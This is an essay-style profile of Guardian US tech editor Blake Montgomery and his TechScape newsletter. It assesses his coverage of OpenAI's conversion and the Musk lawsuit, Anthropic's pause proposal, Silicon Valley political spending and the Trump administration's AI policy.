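# Blake Montgomery's Guardian coverage of AI companies and tech power

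## Who Blake Montgomery is and how TechScape is made

Blake Montgomery is a technology journalist who joined the British newspaper the Guardian as its US technology editor in autumn 2023. In October 2024, Montgomery also took over TechScape, the Guardian's weekly technology newsletter. Much of the work in both jobs covers artificial intelligence companies (above all OpenAI, the maker of the chatbot ChatGPT), their owners, the governments that court or regulate them, and the people affected by the technology.

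Some of this work is news reporting and some is opinion. Much of TechScape is neither, because the newsletter quotes other journalists' reports at length, so another journalist may have written a given paragraph in an edition signed by Montgomery. Only the passages where Montgomery argues in the first person or in the newsletter's own voice count as Montgomery's commentary.

### Career

Montgomery studied English at Stanford University. EdSurge's short staff biography, *Blake Montgomery*, mentions an early job managing content for Cozymeal, a cooking-class company. Montgomery then moved into journalism as a reporter and opinion editor at EdSurge, a publication about the education industry.

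By 2018 Montgomery was at BuzzFeed News, covering first technology and then breaking news. Talking Biz News, a trade site about business journalism, reports that officers in Seattle arrested Montgomery for trespassing that November while the reporter was asking a source for comment, and that the authorities later dropped the charges. The Daily Beast hired Montgomery from BuzzFeed to cover technology and Silicon Valley, starting in July, evidently of 2019.

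Montgomery did not cover tech for the whole stay at The Daily Beast. The site's author page, *Blake Montgomery*, describes a former breaking news reporter and editor who had previously covered tech, and lists stories ranging from court rulings on the 6 January lawsuits to a Texas official's botched mailing of ballot applications. Montgomery returned to technology in the next job, at the technology site Gizmodo. Ahmed (2022), in *Gizmodo hires Montgomery as deputy editor*, announced on 16 February 2022 that Montgomery would edit technology news there and manage a team of reporters.

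The Guardian then hired Montgomery as its US tech editor. Roush (2023) reported the appointment in *Guardian hires Montgomery to be US tech editor* on 26 September 2023, less than two months before OpenAI's board fired and then reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman.

Montgomery's choice of subjects seems to reflect a career as a news reporter and desk editor. *Blake Montgomery*, a machine-compiled profile on journalist.net, lists about twenty Guardian pieces from April to August 2026. Judging by their titles, most are about trials, share offerings, lawsuits, datacenters and Donald Trump. One of the few about a product covers Google's announcement of new glasses and a redesigned search engine, and none is chiefly about how an AI model works. Montgomery writes about who has money and power, how they have recently used it, and who is suing them. Readers who want to know whether a safety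 technique is sound will need other writers.

The latest evidence of Montgomery's work at the Guardian is on the same profile, which has two pieces from August 2026 about the legal troubles of Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. One is recognisably a newsletter, since it also covers smartglasses and a change of leadership in Google's AI division. Montgomery may well still be US technology editor and the writer of TechScape in December 2026, but nothing dated after August confirms it.

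### What TechScape is

The Guardian launched TechScape in 2021 under Alex Hern, then its UK technology editor. In the first edition of the newsletter's new run, in October 2024, Montgomery promised to cover the politics, culture and consequences of technology and the people who make it. With that focus, whom a new AI product enriches and whom it affects come before whether it works.

An edition of TechScape usually covers several of the week's stories. Its difference from Montgomery's news reporting is easiest to see when both cover the same event. After Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI came to trial in April 2026, Montgomery wrote two Guardian pieces about it, headlined "Elon Musk and Sam Altman face off in court over OpenAI's founding mission" and "The personal pettiness of the Elon Musk v OpenAI trial". The first headline would suit any newspaper's court report, while the second is a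 judgment on the whole trial.

Headlines are still weak evidence of a writer's views. At most newspapers someone other than the writer helps write them, and some quote a third party. A July 2026 article under Montgomery's name has a headline about Americans "disgusted" by Trump's cryptocurrency earnings, followed by the words "Obviously a grift". The disgust is that of the more than 400 people whose responses the article gathers, and the article doesn't show whether Montgomery shares it.

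### One edition: the echo chambers

"The fight to see clearly through big tech's echo chambers", an edition from about December 2025, shows how a newsletter is put together. It argues that friendly media make technology seem inevitable, but much of the text is long quotations from Nick Robins-Early, Varsha Bansal and other journalists. Robins-Early supplied the central reporting, on the shows and channels where technology executives can expect a friendly reception. These include TBPN, a live daily programme about technology and business.

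Robins-Early's findings are about media, specifically who runs these shows and who goes on them. Montgomery uses them to make a claim about public understanding by placing them alongside other people's reporting on other subjects, under the heading of a fight to see clearly. That claim can fairly be attributed to Montgomery, but the reporters who gathered the quoted facts deserve the credit for them and the blame for any errors.

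The edition also reports useful applications of AI by governments in Brazil, Germany and Japan, so TechScape does not simply criticize the technology each week. These examples broadly fit the argument that AI's outcomes are not inevitable, because if AI can serve a public purpose in one place and a dubious one in another, somebody is choosing how to use it.

If friendly coverage creates a sense of inevitability, it most likely does so through the questions interviewers don't ask. An interviewer who asks only when a product will arrive and how large it will get has already accepted that it should arrive. After enough such interviews, refusing or regulating the product stops looking like an option. This is plausible, but it is a claim about audiences, so a list of who owns or appears on which show cannot establish it. Testing it would require knowing what regular viewers believe and whether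 they believed it before they started watching.

### The industry's case for its own outlets

Technology investors are open about producing their own media, and the fullest defence of the practice comes from Andreessen Horowitz, a large venture capital firm known as a16z. In 2025 the firm set up a "New Media" team to make videos, essays and podcasts for the companies it invests in. Torenberg, Danco and colleagues (2025), in *What is New Media?*, promised to help founders "win the narrative battle online", a phrase quoted in Robins-Early's report. They compare the firm to Creative Artists Agency, a talent agency founded in 1975 that let actors build careers on their own terms when a few dozen companies controlled Hollywood. In their view, founders who have their own audience no longer have to go through gatekeepers.

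The complaint about gatekeepers is the stronger part of the case. According to a16z's *What is New Media in 2026*, founders used to depend on a small set of newspapers and broadcasters, and "if you ever made them mad, you were in serious trouble". Anything a company published itself counted as public relations, so a founder who wanted to be "authentically understood" had no respectable place to publish. Srinivasan and Torenberg (2025), in *Balaji on How Tech Truly Wins Media*, go further and trace the press's hostility to its finances. They argue that newspapers turned to clickbait and adversarial coverage as their old business model collapsed, and that "going direct" became necessary for technology companies.

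This argument has some merit. A newspaper article may have room for only two sentences from an executive, while TBPN is on air for three hours every weekday, with hosts who know the business. Traditional news outlets also run soft interviews. At The Daily Beast, Montgomery wrote about a former CNN executive who had once been an aide to Andrew Cuomo and later coordinated easy interviews with him while he was governor of New York.

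a16z's defence is weaker against the charge of running an echo chamber, which it addresses directly. The firm quotes an essay on "insider media", made by insiders for insiders, whose writer concedes that outsiders will call it a bubble and replies that "the proximity is very much the product". The firm agrees, adding only that the circle of insiders can keep growing, so that more founders get attention each year. That helps founders, but it doesn't help an outsider find out whether a company's product is safe or its accounts are sound, which was the worry in TechScape. Torenberg and colleagues even advertise that the firm's incentives are "completely aligned" with those of the companies it promotes, which gives founders a reason to sign up but should make listeners cautious.

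If Srinivasan and Torenberg are right about clickbait, that is a reason to trust newspapers less, but not a reason to trust a channel that an investor runs for its own investments. The insiders' account does limit Montgomery's argument, however. In a medium where the public may listen but "is never the audience being catered to", the people most likely to come away thinking a technology is inevitable are other founders, investors and recruits, many of whom already thought so. The effect on everyone else could be small, unless legislators and newspaper editors are listening too.

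On 2 April 2026, four months after the edition, OpenAI bought the friendly tech talk show TBPN. Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* (2026) described the purchase as part of an effort to shape the public conversation about AI as well as release AI tools. Altman wrote of the hosts, "I don't expect them to go any easier on us". In a staff message that OpenAI (2026) published, the executive Fidji Simo promised that TBPN would keep choosing its guests and making its own editorial decisions, and wrote that the agreement explicitly protects this.

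The rest of the message makes the promise harder to rely on. TBPN would be part of OpenAI's strategy organisation, and Simo looked forward to using the hosts' talent for communications and marketing outside the show. The hosts would therefore interview OpenAI's competitors and critics while also helping to promote OpenAI. They may do both honestly, but the purchase makes Robins-Early's choice of TBPN as an example look shrewd, and it gives the edition's argument more support than it had when Montgomery wrote it.

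### Reading the newsletter for its author's views

Three features of a newsletter like this are decent evidence of what its writer thinks. The first is a recurring subject. A single edition on datacenters may only mean that they were in the news, but a run of such editions over a year suggests that Montgomery thinks they matter. The second is framing, as in the echo chambers edition. The third and best is an outright verdict in Montgomery's own voice, because Montgomery has then taken responsibility for a claim that readers can check against later events.

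Beyond that, the newsletter reveals little about Montgomery's own views. Quoting a colleague at length suggests that Montgomery finds the report sound and important, but not necessarily that Montgomery agrees with every sentence. These quotations are harder to interpret because Montgomery, as an editor, may have assigned or edited some of the reports. Omissions are harder still, since another reporter may have been covering the subject that week. A writer who produces a few hundred words on the news every week also doesn't have to develop an overall position, so any general theory of AI that a reader draws from TechScape will partly be the reader's own.

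### The Guardian's agreement with OpenAI

The Guardian has a commercial interest in OpenAI, the company Montgomery covers most. On 14 February 2025, OpenAI and the Guardian's publisher, Guardian Media Group, announced what they called a strategic partnership. According to OpenAI (2025), ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users would get access to Guardian journalism and extended summaries of it, with attribution and links. The Guardian would roll out ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for businesses, and use it to develop new tools for readers and for its own operations. Press Gazette, which covers the news trade, reported that the Guardian receives compensation for the use of its work, but OpenAI's announcement does not include the amount.

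Such agreements are common. Engadget's *The Guardian is the latest news organization to partner with OpenAI* dates the first to the Associated Press in 2023 and describes a "flood" since. The Guardian still has an interest at stake, because its publisher now earns money from OpenAI. The publisher's finance chief, Keith Underwood, welcomed the deal partly because it would expand the newspaper's reach. A newspaper that depends on a technology company for readers has some of the problem that TechScape described in the friendly shows, though in a much milder form.

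The Guardian also has interests that favour tougher coverage of AI companies. Because it licenses its archive, it benefits if those companies have to pay for the material they use, so coverage that sides with writers and publishers in copyright disputes would help it financially. It also competes with podcasts and company channels for attention, which gives it a stake in the dispute over echo chambers.

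There is no sign that the agreement has softened Montgomery's coverage. The pieces from June 2026 include a report on a lawsuit by a Canadian mother who alleges that ChatGPT led her daughter to kill herself, and an edition headlined "Anthropic surges as OpenAI struggles to keep up". But pressure of this kind would be most likely to affect which stories are dropped, and readers cannot see that from published articles. Disclosing the agreement would at least let them judge for themselves. It is unclear whether Montgomery's pieces on OpenAI routinely mention it, or ever do.

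## OpenAI, Musk and whether AI companies' safety claims can be trusted

Montgomery repeatedly argues that money, rivalry and personal grievance explain most of what the leaders of AI companies do, although they say they are protecting humanity or working for its benefit. OpenAI is the main example. Montgomery made this argument about OpenAI and Elon Musk in the spring of 2026, when they met in court, and in June raised similar doubts about Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude.

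### From charity to company

Altman, Musk and nine others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit that would develop AI for the good of humanity. Musk gave it about $38m. Within two years the founders were discussing a for-profit company, which could raise far more than donors would give, and they fell out over who would control it. Early in 2018 Musk proposed either taking a majority stake in a for-profit subsidiary or merging OpenAI into Tesla, his car company. The others refused, and Musk left the board that February. OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in 2019, and Microsoft began investing in it the same year.

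The nonprofit's board still controlled the business, at least on paper. Its power to dismiss the chief executive was the nonprofit's main way to put its mission ahead of investors. In November 2023 the board fired Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with its members. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were on their way out.

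Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its founding promise. In May 2025 the company dropped a plan that would have ended its nonprofit's control, and that October it completed a different for-profit conversion. The nonprofit received 26% of a new company, OpenAI Group PBC, and Microsoft received 27%. The new company is a public benefit corporation (PBC), so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests.

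### "The personal pettiness"

Montgomery's "The personal pettiness of the Elon Musk v OpenAI trial" appeared in April 2026, as the case reached a jury in Oakland, California. Montgomery expected a quarrel between two men who dislike each other, from which the public would learn little. In Montgomery's view, the trial could have addressed larger questions. OpenAI was a charity that had promised to build a powerful technology safely and for everyone, and it then became one of the most valuable private companies in the world. A court might have asked whether such a company can still be trusted with safety, or what it owes the public.

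Musk presented himself as the defender of OpenAI's original mission, but Montgomery objects that Musk's own AI company, xAI, has a poor record. Around the start of 2026, people on X, Musk's social network, used xAI's chatbot Grok to alter photographs of real women and girls so that they appeared undressed. xAI restricted the feature only after a public outcry and inquiries by regulators. The company could have blocked these foreseeable requests sooner without a breakthrough in AI safety. Montgomery also cites pollution from the gas turbines xAI has run to power its datacenters around Memphis, Tennessee, where residents and environmental groups complain about the air.

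The private notes of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and another co-founder, make OpenAI's side look little better. Fortune (2026) called them the most damaging single piece of evidence for the claim that OpenAI's leaders had misled Musk. In September 2017, during the argument over control, Brockman wrote, "This is the only chance we have to get out from Elon", and went on to ask, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" That November, he and Altman assured Musk at a meeting that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. Afterward, Brockman worried in writing about professing that commitment and then changing course a few months later.

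Brockman's notes had legal weight because a donor challenging a charity over a past gift generally has to show deception at the time of giving. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers quoted them in January 2026 when she refused to end the case before trial. They also fit Montgomery's argument unusually well, since they show Brockman wanting both to make money and to be rid of Musk. But Public Notice's *Musk aims to kneecap OpenAI with Altman trollsuit* quotes another line, "It'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him". This private remark suggests that Brockman, who seems to have wanted a billion dollars, also worried about how he might get it.

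Montgomery understandably saw little to welcome in either possible outcome. A Musk victory would have crippled a competitor of xAI, while an Altman victory would have removed an obstacle to an enormous IPO and left the conversion in place.

This argument is flawed because it judges a lawsuit largely by the character of the people in it. Rivals bring many useful lawsuits because they have the money to sue and a reason to look for wrongdoing. California's attorney general had declined to join this one in 2025, which left a rival to pursue the claim. Musk was also asking for more than revenge. He was claiming up to $134bn, and shortly before the trial he asked the court to send any damages to OpenAI's charity. A payment near that size would have mattered to the public even if Musk was petty.

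### What the jury decided

The jury did not decide whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed a charity or unjustly enriched themselves. On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, the nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and found that Musk had sued too late. Gonzalez Rogers accepted their finding, saying that a substantial amount of evidence supported it and that she had been ready to dismiss the case "on the spot". The related claim against Microsoft also failed. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) reproduced part of the verdict form, on which the jurors answered only the questions about the statute of limitations, the time limit for suing.

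Montgomery's edition on the verdict, "What did we learn from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's courtroom drama?", used the phrase "resounding victory". That is a fair description of the result, since OpenAI won quickly and kept its leaders, its structure and its route to the stock market. It would be misleading as a description of the argument about the charity, because the speed of the verdict shows only that the jurors found the question of dates easy to decide.

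Musk called the decision a "calendar technicality". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) likewise said the verdict was reached "essentially on a technicality". OpenAI's lawyer rejected that description and called the verdict substantive. The lawyer's reply has some merit, because time limits of this kind usually run from the point at which the person suing knew, or should have known, about the harm. A finding that Musk sued too late therefore weakens his story that he was fooled for years, since it implies that he could have seen what was happening much earlier, but it doesn't establish that OpenAI's conduct was proper.

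Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. According to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*, he argued that the ruling would set a precedent for looting charities and discourage Americans from giving. It is unclear whether he has filed the appeal. The July filing covered in MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) belongs to a separate suit, in which Musk's company xAI accused OpenAI of taking its trade secrets.

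### Greed or the cost of chips

Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, explained the conversion without blaming anyone's character, arguing that a nonprofit can hardly fund frontier AI. OpenAI's lawyers made a similar argument at trial, saying the restructuring was necessary to compete with Google DeepMind. They also pointed out that Musk had proposed a for-profit structure, provided he kept control.

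This is a serious difficulty for Montgomery's account, because "money" can mean two things in it. It can mean personal enrichment, such as Brockman's billion dollars, or the billions OpenAI spends on chips, which even a selfless founder would have needed to build the most capable models. Much of what OpenAI did after 2017 is consistent with either motive, so we cannot tell from the conversion alone which one mattered more.

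Kreps's argument does not answer every complaint. OpenAI may have needed investors, but that does not mean it needed to give Musk assurances that its president privately doubted. The need for capital also does not determine how much of the company the charity should keep. At the $852bn valuation reported in May, a 26% share would be worth roughly $220bn on paper, if later fundraising had not reduced that share. That would make the nonprofit extraordinarily rich, which is hard to reconcile with Musk's accusation that Altman and Brockman stole it. Critics can reply that the nonprofit used to control the whole enterprise, and that a large shareholding is a poor substitute if the nonprofit can't stop a dangerous product. However, the events of November 2023 suggest that its earlier control was weaker than it looked.

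### What the public learned

Montgomery was partly right to predict that the public would learn little from the trial. Gonzalez Rogers made clear early on that she did not want a debate about the dangers of AI, and she ruled that the risk of human extinction was outside the scope of the case. The jury heard a dispute over promises, donations and dates, and the public learned almost nothing about whether OpenAI's models are safe or who should decide when they are.

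The trial revealed more than Montgomery expected about whether the leaders' own words can be trusted. Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyers fought to keep xAI's safety record out of the case and lost. OpenAI's lawyer confronted Musk about calling OpenAI's safety team "jackasses". Musk also admitted that he did not know what "safety cards" were, although xAI publishes these documents, which describe how a developer tested a model and what risks it found. A chief executive can delegate such paperwork, but Musk had presented himself in court as taking AI safety more seriously than his rivals.

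Musk also conceded under cross-examination that xAI had "partly" used OpenAI's models to train Grok through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. He called it a general practice among AI companies. The admission has little to do with charity law, but companies seldom volunteer such facts about the industry.

Several witnesses also described concerns about Altman's truthfulness, including Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two members of the board that fired him. The public already knew the board's short statement from 2023, but now it had testimony from people who had made the decision. Altman testified for about four hours. Ars Technica's *Altman forced to confront claims at OpenAI trial* (2026) describes him as jittery at first and then calm. It reports his long-standing explanation that Musk sued for revenge because the founders had not made him chief executive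 and because xAI had fallen behind. That explanation is close to Montgomery's own reading of Musk, though Altman had a clear interest in promoting it.

By the second week other journalists were reaching similar conclusions. Bloomberg Government's *Musk v. OpenAI Leaves Both Sides Bruised* (2026) reports Max Chafkin's view that both sides were surrendering the "moral high ground" that had once set OpenAI apart. Kreps disagreed that a charity could have paid for all this, but she told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the trial was a reminder of how much a handful of tech leaders, and the rivalries between them, will shape AI's future. The pettiness was informative because, if a few people can steer an important technology, it matters a good deal whether they lie or bear grudges. A trial about their conduct is one of the few times they have to answer questions under oath.

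Twelve former employees told the court in April 2025 that OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit roots. They also accused Altman of lying to staff about his part in agreements that barred departing employees from ever disparaging the company. Such agreements matter when judging safety claims, because the people best able to contradict a company about its precautions have often just left it. None of the Guardian pieces from April to August 2026 listed on *Blake Montgomery* appears to be mainly about safety researchers leaving AI companies, so readers in that period would have had to learn about the subject from Montgomery's colleagues.

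### Anthropic's pause and its share sale

Seven former leaders of OpenAI founded Anthropic, which has a stronger reputation for caution than either of the companies in the trial, so it is a harder test of Montgomery's scepticism. On 4 June 2026, days after filing confidentially for an IPO, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, an essay on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic wrote that this had not happened and was not inevitable, but that it was delegating a growing share of its own development work to AI and that full recursive self-improvement could arrive before most institutions were ready.

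In "All signs point to Trump pushing AI growth", an edition from the same month, Montgomery contrasted Anthropic's call for a pause with its plans to sell shares and its continuing work on new models. The contrast raised the question of whether a company that believed its own warning would do either. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) also raised the timing of the call. Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) recalled an old accusation that the company engages in "doom marketing", advertising its products by describing how dangerous they are.

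Anthropic's request was more conditional than much of the coverage suggested. Nolan (2026), *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, appeared under a headline saying that the company "urges a global pause". In the essay quoted in the Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026), Anthropic argued for having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" work on the most capable models. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, and Marina Favaro, who heads the company's research institute, wrote the essay. They wanted time for society to adapt and for research on alignment, the work of making AI systems act on human values and intentions. As The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported, they also wanted laboratories to be able to verify that their rivals had slowed down. They argued that without such verification, a company that stopped alone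 would let the "least cautious" developers catch up.

If this reasoning is sound, Anthropic can keep building and raising money without contradicting itself, just as a country can favour a disarmament treaty and keep its weapons until the other side signs. But a conditional offer requires nothing of Anthropic until its conditions are met, and the company chose conditions that nobody expected to be met soon. A freeze would also have come at a convenient time for Anthropic, which Montgomery had just described as surging past OpenAI. The share sale gives Anthropic a motive to exaggerate its models' power but also a reason not to frighten investors with talk of a halt, so we can't tell from the timing which motive prevailed.

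Even if Anthropic is entirely sincere, it could be wrong. The Internet Governance Project, which studies internet policy, has published research challenging the premise that self-improving software would lead to an autonomous, all-powerful system. Readers who accept that research have a reason, unrelated to the IPO, to reject the pause.

A better test is whether a company accepts burdens regardless of what its competitors do. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", that went further than the June text. *'Pace the Frontier,' They Say. But Who Sets the Pace?* (Hendrix, 2026) recounts that Amodei wrote that companies must slow how fast they improve their models' capabilities, though without halting training. He proposed common standards and limits among democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian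 governments. He also committed Anthropic, whatever anyone else did, to giving outside evaluators continuing access like that of employees. This is stronger evidence than Montgomery had in June. What evaluators find inside the company could embarrass it, provided they are free to publish it.

Altman and Musk both endorsed Amodei's call, four months after facing each other in court. The endorsements required little of them and fit Montgomery's view that such men readily invoke safety. David Sacks, an investor and former AI adviser to Donald Trump, supported slowing down but attacked Amodei's framing. Sacks wrote that if Anthropic's unreleased models were frightening, it should slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He also questioned the independence of METR, a leading outside evaluator, which he described as intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff. If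 he is right about that, the commitment to evaluators provides less assurance than it appears to.

Sacks also argued that AI companies face lawsuits if their products cause a serious cyberattack, and that customers dislike models that behave unpredictably, so caution may be good business. This weakens his own side's case as well as Anthropic's. A commercial motive, which Montgomery treats as a reason to doubt a safety claim, can be a reason to believe it where the law makes harm expensive, and the company's sincerity then matters less.

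## Tech executives, Trump and the regulation of AI

Montgomery objects to how much political power a few AI executives have, and he would object even if they were perfectly honest. He doesn't set this out as a theory in any single edition of TechScape, but over two years he has described how very rich people gain influence over the US government through campaign money, the platforms they own and their access to Donald Trump, and how American AI policy partly reflects what they want.

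### Musk's platform and Trump's telephone

Montgomery took over TechScape a few weeks before the 2024 presidential election. Musk was campaigning for Trump and owned X, one of the main places where Americans argued about the campaign. The newsletter treated the site as his political instrument. When Musk agreed to buy it in 2022, when it was still called Twitter, he said that it "must be politically neutral" to deserve public trust. OPB's *2 years in, Trump surrogate Elon Musk has remade X* (2024) reported that by October 2024 he had put $75m into his own super PAC, a campaign group that can raise and spend unlimited sums, and was using X to cheer Trump on.

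Musk tried to help Trump win, but it is hard to say whether he made a difference. Trump won all seven battleground states against a governing party that voters blamed for high inflation, and he might have won them without X.

TechScape also covered the other chief executives who were calling Trump that autumn. The evidence for these calls was thin at the time because it came from Trump, who was in a close race and had an obvious reason to say that powerful people were calling him. Fortune (2024) reported his claims that Sundar Pichai of Google had complimented his stint serving fries at a McDonald's, and that Tim Cook of Apple had discussed the company's troubles in Europe, including a $14bn tax bill. Later events made the general picture more believable. Pichai, Cook and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta attended the inauguration in January 2025. Musk and David Sacks took formal roles in the administration,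 according to a Washington Post article excerpted in Political Wire's *Silicon Valley’s Trump-Era Playbook Is Falling Apart* (2026). Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, told Axios that Trump answers his texts at any hour (*Trump bets party, presidency on AI*, 2025).

Access may not have produced the policy, however. An administration official gave a simpler explanation in Semafor's *Trump is betting his presidency on AI*, saying that Trump became keener on AI when he saw how much the companies could invest. A big car company might promise $5bn or $10bn, and the big AI companies can raise and spend far more. If that is right, Trump would have backed the industry even if nobody had called him. Musk's history also suggests this, because he and Trump fell out in public in June 2025 and the White House still published an AI action plan, "Winning the AI Race", the next month.

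Montgomery could answer that being able to promise such sums is itself political power. That seems right, but it is a different kind of power from a donation or a phone call, and stricter limits on campaign money would not reduce it.

### Billionaires in the California primaries

The June 2026 edition "Anthropic surges as OpenAI struggles to keep up" also covered Silicon Valley billionaires' record spending on California's primary elections, and linked it to their wish to shape regulation. Smith (2026), in *Tech Bet Big on California — and Voters Shrugged*, wrote that executives such as the Google co-founder Sergey Brin had been upfront about wanting to blunt the long-standing influence of labour unions.

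To the donors, this is ordinary politics. Unions have spent money on California's elections for decades, and executives are citizens whom the resulting laws affect. Brin had spent nothing on the state's elections for more than 15 years, until a union-backed wealth tax looked likely to reach the November ballot. Hase (2026) reported in *Silicon Valley Donors Poured $194M Into California Politics* that he had given $85m by late July. A man who pays to defeat a tax on himself is hardly subverting democracy. But the scale of his spending is a problem, because a union has to collect its money from thousands of members, who can vote its leaders out, while Brin needed nobody's agreement. His spending is also weak evidence about AI policy, because he seems to have been worried mainly about the tax.

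In the most visible race, for governor, the industry's favourite was Matt Mahan, the mayor of San José. He won less than 4% of the vote despite more than $13m in direct contributions and more than $21m in outside spending on his behalf. These figures come from Phoenix Project's *The Astroturf Network Goes Statewide*. The group campaigns against such donors, but its report also shows that eleven of the twelve state legislature candidates backed by two new PACs with ties to Silicon Valley won their primaries. KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, likewise found that most of the industry's preferred candidates lost, while the industry's super PACs won some notable victories.

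Campaign money probably has more effect in races where few voters know the candidates, such as those for the state legislature. Montgomery should worry about those races more than about Mahan's campaign, because state legislators write the AI bills that a governor then signs or vetoes.

The donors also adapted quickly. According to the Washington Examiner's *Tech billionaires line up behind Xavier Becerra in California governor race* (2026), Garry Tan, head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, and Evan Spiegel, a co-founder of Snap, each gave Becerra the maximum of $39,200 on 26 June. Such sums could not decide a governor's race, but they might help the donors get a hearing afterwards. In ABC7 News' *Silicon Valley spent big in California's primary election* (2026), the strategist Shaudi Fulp described the change more generously as a move from "transactional politics" towards building lasting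 coalitions.

### SB 1047 and the fight over state laws

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill to regulate frontier AI models that cost more than $100m to train. Developers would have had to write and follow safety plans, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, days before Montgomery took over TechScape. Newsom objected that it singled out models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them.

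AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* describes SB 1047 as a "narrow regulatory intervention" that large parts of the industry nevertheless fought fiercely. But the billionaires were divided, with OpenAI and Meta opposing the bill and Musk, whom TechScape would soon cover for weeks, publicly supporting it.

The industry's larger aim has been federal preemption, the use of national law or policy to block or override state laws on AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them. His executive order could not repeal state laws, so companies still needed Congress. *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* (2026), an article excerpted by Senator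 Warren's office, describes companies lobbying harder in June 2026, as the chances of a bill that year shrank "by the day".

Companies say they need one national rule instead of a "patchwork" of state laws. A developer sells the same model in every state, so it may have to build the model to suit the strictest state's law. Legislators in California would then be governing people in Ohio who cannot vote for them. This is a good argument for a national law, but a much worse one for stopping the states before a national law exists, as the 2025 ban would have done.

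Montgomery does not appear to have written an article mainly about SB 1047 or preemption. Montgomery's opinion of AI regulation is easier to find in the coverage of Trump's orders.

### Was Trump copying Xi Jinping?

On 12 May 2026 the Guardian published *Trump Heads to China to Spread the Gospel of American Tech* (Montgomery, 2026), an analysis of Trump's coming visit to Beijing. Trump was taking Cook, Musk and the heads of several chip and network companies, but not Huang. Montgomery describes these guests as the products of a "hands-free policy" towards technology, and writes that the administration is meanwhile "taking cues from China's more stringent approach to AI". Chinese law requires AI companies to submit their models to the government, which reviews them for security and political sensitivity.

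As evidence, Montgomery cited an order Trump was considering that would require companies to submit their newest models to the White House. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had just agreed to national security reviews by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Vice-president JD Vance had also asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to Mythos, a model with powerful cybersecurity abilities.

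This evidence shows that the US government wanted to inspect powerful models before their public release, but not that the idea came from China. None of the American measures Montgomery lists involved checking a chatbot's political opinions, which is a large part of Beijing's inspections.

There was also a domestic precedent. Five days earlier, in *Trump’s AI policies sound oh so familiar*, Nusca (2026) had compared Trump's plans with Joe Biden's. Under Biden, the government's AI Safety Institute signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, and CAISI is the same institute under a new name. Trump was arguably taking cues from his predecessor.

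### From May to June

The June edition "All signs point to Trump pushing AI growth" took almost the opposite view. It presented Trump as favouring minimal regulation and putting growth ahead of safety, and also covered possible government investment in the big AI companies.

On 15 May Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that disagreement among officials was delaying the federal response to the newest models. Later that month Trump invited AI executives to the Oval Office to watch him sign an order, then cancelled hours beforehand. "We're leading China," he told reporters, and said he did not want to get in the way of that lead. On 2 June he signed a version that, as Carnegie Endowment (2026) explained, created a voluntary programme in which the government tests powerful new models thirty days before their release, down from ninety in the cancelled draft. On 5 June he signed a memorandum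 telling the military and the intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. Fudan University (2026) read the two documents much as TechScape did, as a sign that Trump had not abandoned his "innovation-first, low-regulation orientation".

The testing that Montgomery described in May as a requirement had therefore become voluntary. Still, "all signs" was too strong, because one of the signs was a new testing programme. Hendrix (2026) noted in *A Big AI Week in Washington* that the final order closely resembled the cancelled draft. Humans First, one of the right-wing groups worried about AI, welcomed the final order. The group also warned against relying on "Big Tech extremists" to do the right thing voluntarily, as AFP reported in *As Trump cheerleads for AI some in MAGA world fret*.

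By the end of June the system was less voluntary in practice. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted. The company said it did not think this should become "the long-term default". MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, called the result a "de-facto licensing regime". The May analysis has so far proved more accurate about government control than the June edition, although the June edition described the formal rules correctly.

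Both can be true, because a government can want AI companies to grow quickly and also want to decide who gets their most dangerous products. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) describes how the administration pursued both aims, opposing regulation in public while intervening company by company, with few published standards. This supports Montgomery's wider argument about access better than either edition does. A published rule applies to a company whether or not its chief executive has access to the president, but that access matters a great deal when officials decide case by case. Even so, OpenAI had to hold back its model although Altman had plenty of access.

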